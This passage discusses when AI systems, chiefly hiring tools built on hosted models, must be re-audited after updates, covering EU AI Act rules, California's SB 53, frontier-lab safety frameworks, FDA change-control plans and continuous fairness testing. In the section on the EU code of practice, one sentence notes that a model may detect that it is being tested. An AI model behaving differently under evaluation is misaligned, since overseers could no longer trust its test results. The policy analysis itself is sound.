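The definition works less well when several systems depend on each other. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses those estimates to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The maker updates the first system under a plan declared in advance and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The estimates then mean something slightly different, so the ward alarm may get worse although nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily had a substantial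 modification. An auditor would have to retest the two together to find the problem.

In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes require a repeat audit. Schnurr recommends listing changes that do and don't, as the EU already does for medical software. Such lists would help with common cases like a switch to a new model, but they would be less useful for retraining, because the same procedure can be harmless one month and harmful the next.

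### Triggers for general-purpose and frontier models

Separate EU rules cover the general-purpose models inside such tools. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that alters someone else's model becomes the provider of the result if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

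Fine-tuning for hiring would come nowhere near that. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a vendor fine-tunes all its weights on 20,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each. For the same model, computing power grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the vendor's share is:

(20,000 × 1,000) / 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.0002%

That could still be enough to teach the model a recruiter's racial bias. The test does not help decide when to repeat a bias audit, though it may be a sensible way to decide who should document a general-purpose model.

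California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law largely lets companies decide which modifications are substantial, and each large developer must explain its criteria in its safety framework. Readers can compare a developer's decisions with those criteria, but a developer that dislikes reporting has a reason to choose criteria that few modifications meet. The reports also concern catastrophic risks rather than discrimination.

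The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has more detailed rules on reusing old evidence. Companies sign it voluntarily. Its safety chapter lets a signatory do less testing, and skip independent outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The comparison covers one risk at a time, such as help with cyberattacks, and has three main conditions:

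1. The company has found no materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on quick tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin.
3. The company knows of no other difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk.

The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, which limits how many successors a company can cover with one old result. Setting conditions for treating a new model as the same as the reference model is clearly better than assuming that each version resembles the last. The second condition is the weakest because it relies on a quick test, which may miss a new ability, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

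The code also requires a signatory to update a model's safety report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, perhaps because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the signatory is making the change, it must update the report before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for instance, the model hasn't changed.

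Companies' own safety frameworks have used both dates and amounts of progress as triggers. In the table, "effective compute" is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

| Framework | When the company tests or reports again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | After every doubling of effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
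| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For new frontier models, and for changes that make an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months |

The numerical triggers were easier to check, at least for someone inside the company. But they could miss an important change that used little computing power, such as giving a model new tools. OpenAI's 2025 wording covers that case but leaves more to the company's judgement. None of these triggers would prompt a new test for racial disparity.

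### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes before they happen. A medical device maker normally needs a new FDA review for a significant change. A 2022 law allows it to submit a predetermined change control plan instead, and FDA guidance from December 2024 explains how this works for AI.

An FDA discussion paper from 2019 illustrates the idea with software for intensive care. The software reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and raises an alarm when the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer expects to reduce false alarms once it has more data. Under the current guidance, it would proceed as follows:

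1. Describe the planned change, which is to retrain the software so that it raises fewer false alarms without missing more unstable patients.
2. Write a protocol for the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the update will reach hospitals.
3. Assess the benefits and risks of the change, including how it might affect particular groups of patients.
4. Submit the plan to the FDA together with the application for the device.
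5. After authorisation, retrain the software and run the agreed tests.
6. Release the update without another review if it passes, and keep a record of the results.

Suppose the first version catches 90% of unstable patients and the plan forbids any fall below that. A new version that halves the false alarms can go to hospitals if it catches 91%, but not if it catches 86%. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer might also discover that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The manufacturer would need a new review before selling the software for that purpose, because the plan covered only false alarms.

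The manufacturer can't easily choose a convenient test after seeing the results, and patients don't have to wait for a review of every improvement. But the FDA has to judge the tests before anyone knows what the new version will get wrong. A plan that checks only overall accuracy could let through a version that is worse for one group, as happened with the model that predicted hospital admissions from laboratory results.

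The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Under *Recital 128*, changes to such a system aren't substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the conformity assessment. An outside body may review that assessment for a medical device, but a hiring vendor would do the assessment itself and so would in effect approve its own future changes.

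### A redirect in the fourth month

Suppose the employer's auditor tests the hiring tool on 12 January. On 20 April, the provider of the tool's model starts redirecting requests for that model to its successor and announces the change in its changelog the same day.

| Rule | Effect of the redirect | Next test of hiring bias |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | None stated | By the following 12 January |
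| Digital Services Act | None, as the tool isn't a very large platform | None |
| AI Act, before December 2027 | None, as the high-risk duties haven't started | None |
| AI Act, once the duties apply | The vendor must decide whether the modification is substantial | Straight away if it is |
| SB 53 and the EU code | The model's developer may have to report on catastrophic risks | None |
| An FDA-style plan, if one existed for hiring | The vendor may switch only if the new model passes | Before the switch |

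In New York the employer could go on using the January audit for another 267 days. Suppose 50 Black applicants apply each day, and the new model selects 5 percentage points fewer of them than the old one did. By the time the next audit is due, the redirect has cost this many of them an interview:

267 × 50 × 0.05 ≈ 668

The AI Act could do much better, but only if the vendor notices the redirect. The vendor must monitor its system after selling it, but Facchini finds no notice period in the Act for changes to the model inside the system. Article 25(4) partly addresses this by requiring suppliers to agree in writing with the vendor on the information the vendor needs to comply, which could include notice of redirects. Since the July 2026 regulation, breaches of this article can also lead to fines.

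An FDA-style plan would in principle protect applicants best, but the hiring vendor couldn't follow it because it learns of the redirect on the day it happens and can't test the successor first. The manufacturer of the intensive-care software, by contrast, decides when to release an update. The hiring vendor could suspend the tool until it has tested the successor, or use a pinned snapshot and choose when to switch.

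### Facchini's proposals

Facchini wants regulators to base the timing of re-audits on changes to the model, and to require providers to announce those changes and identify the model in every response. The proposals depend on one another because an employer can't repeat an audit after a change it doesn't know about.

A rule should require a new audit whenever a different model starts answering requests, whatever the provider calls the change. A rule that applied only when a provider announced a model's retirement would have covered `gemini-2.0-flash`, since Google announced in February 2026 that it would shut that model down in June, but it would have missed `gemini-3.7-flash`, because Google redirected requests for that name to another model without shutting the name down.

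Facchini suggests that the version record include the model name the customer requested, the model that answered, and a fingerprint of the configuration. The first two would immediately reveal a redirect if the provider reported them honestly. Facchini also advises organisations to treat a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit, but OpenAI's fingerprints varied so much, even for a dated snapshot, that an employer following this advice would have to audit continually. The advice would be practical only if each part of the system had its own identifying code.

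Auditors also need their own records. Facchini recommends keeping the exact prompt, the scale of the answers, and the rules for currency and rounding. Otherwise, a later auditor who rounds differently could mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the model.

Providers have some fair objections to having to announce every change. A company that adjusts its servers every week would send customers many notices that few would read, and details of a new safety filter could help people get around it. A short notice would meet most of these objections if it gave only the date, the part that changed and the kind of request affected. A provider could make an urgent security fix first and send the notice a day later. The case for letting a provider replace a whole model without warning seems much weaker.

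### Cost, vague triggers and split updates

The usual complaint about event triggers is cost. Suppose a full audit costs $20,000, a rerun of the 1,000 pairs costs $1,000, and the model changes three times in a year:

| Rule | Cost for the year |
|---|---|
| One full audit a year | $20,000 |
| A full audit at the start and after every change | $80,000 |
| One full audit, with a rerun after every change | $23,000 |

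The prices are invented, but reruns should generally be much cheaper because the auditor has already written the applications. If a rerun shows a disparity above the agreed limit, the employer can pay for a full audit. A small employer shouldn't have to bear even the cost of a rerun alone. The vendor could run the test once for customers who use the same settings, though employers with their own prompts or cutoffs would need a separate check.

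A fixed rerun also makes it clearer when an audit must be repeated. Regulators would only need to decide whether the model has changed, not whether the change is "substantial", and the test would show how much it affected hiring. The rule would still be vague for changes to prompts and filters. A regulator could require a rerun for any edit to the system prompt, but vendors might then stop fixing small mistakes in it. Schnurr similarly worries that a broad definition in the AI Act would discourage companies from improving their systems.

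A narrow definition has the opposite problem, because a company can split one large change into several small ones. Suppose a rule requires a new audit when an update raises the disparity by more than 2 percentage points. A vendor makes four updates that each raise it by 1.5 points:

4 × 1.5 = 6 points

No single update crosses the limit. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, as a backstop, but warns that this would increase the burden on companies. It would be simpler to compare each new version with the last audited one, rather than with the version just before it. The second update would then put the system 3 points above the audited result and trigger a new audit. With only 1,000 pairs, a 3-point rise would be hard to measure exactly, although a 6-point rise would be easy to detect.

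### Continuous auditing

If the model can change on any day, an organisation could test it continuously. Facchini takes this idea from Minkkinen and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that organisations run near-real-time checks on the AI systems they operate. Other researchers propose running fairness tests automatically with every change, as programmers already do to catch bugs. That suits a company that makes its own changes, but an employer using a hosted model would have to start the tests when the provider announces a change, and run some on a schedule in case the provider changes the model without announcing it.

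Scheduled tests also catch problems that event triggers miss. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes software that the delivery company Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020 its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% because the pandemic had changed what people bought. A trigger based on software updates would have missed this, and a yearly audit might have found it only months later. A hiring tool could have the same problem if applicants changed how they write résumés, and only a test with recent applications would reveal it.

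Brecker and colleagues based their study on 25 interviews with people who build, assess or study AI systems. They conclude that changing systems need continuous assessment, but that this is possible only to a limited extent. The interviews took place between August and November 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release, so the experts had little experience of today's hosted models. Automated tests of a text model have become very cheap since then, but it is still not cheap to interview recruiters or check how people act on the tool's answers.

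A continuous check also needs a plan for responding to the problems it finds. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text on AI systems that handle personal data, calls monitoring useless without one. For the hiring tool, the plan could be to return to the previous model if it is still available, or to have recruiters read the applications themselves until the vendor fixes the fault.

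People can also learn to satisfy a test that never changes. Facchini cites ride-sharing research that Mejia and Parker published in 2021. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a passenger before accepting a trip, the researchers no longer found the discrimination that earlier studies had documented at acceptance, but they did find it in cancellations afterward. Monitoring only acceptances would have missed it. An auditor of the hiring tool should therefore keep some fixed pairs for comparison over time, add new ones, and sometimes test a different stage, such as who gets an offer after the interview.

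Even frequent testing is not independent if the employer writes the tests, runs them and decides which results to keep. An outside auditor could keep the test questions and receive the answers directly, while the employer paid for the computing. Auditors would then use the yearly audit to review the tests and study what automated tests can't cover.

An employer could put much of this into a contract without waiting for a new law. It could require the vendor to use pinned snapshots, pass on notices within a day, rerun the January pairs before any planned change of model, and keep the results. The vendor would find it harder to promise that the model will stay the same, because the company serving the model doesn't promise that to the vendor in any of the public contracts Facchini examined.
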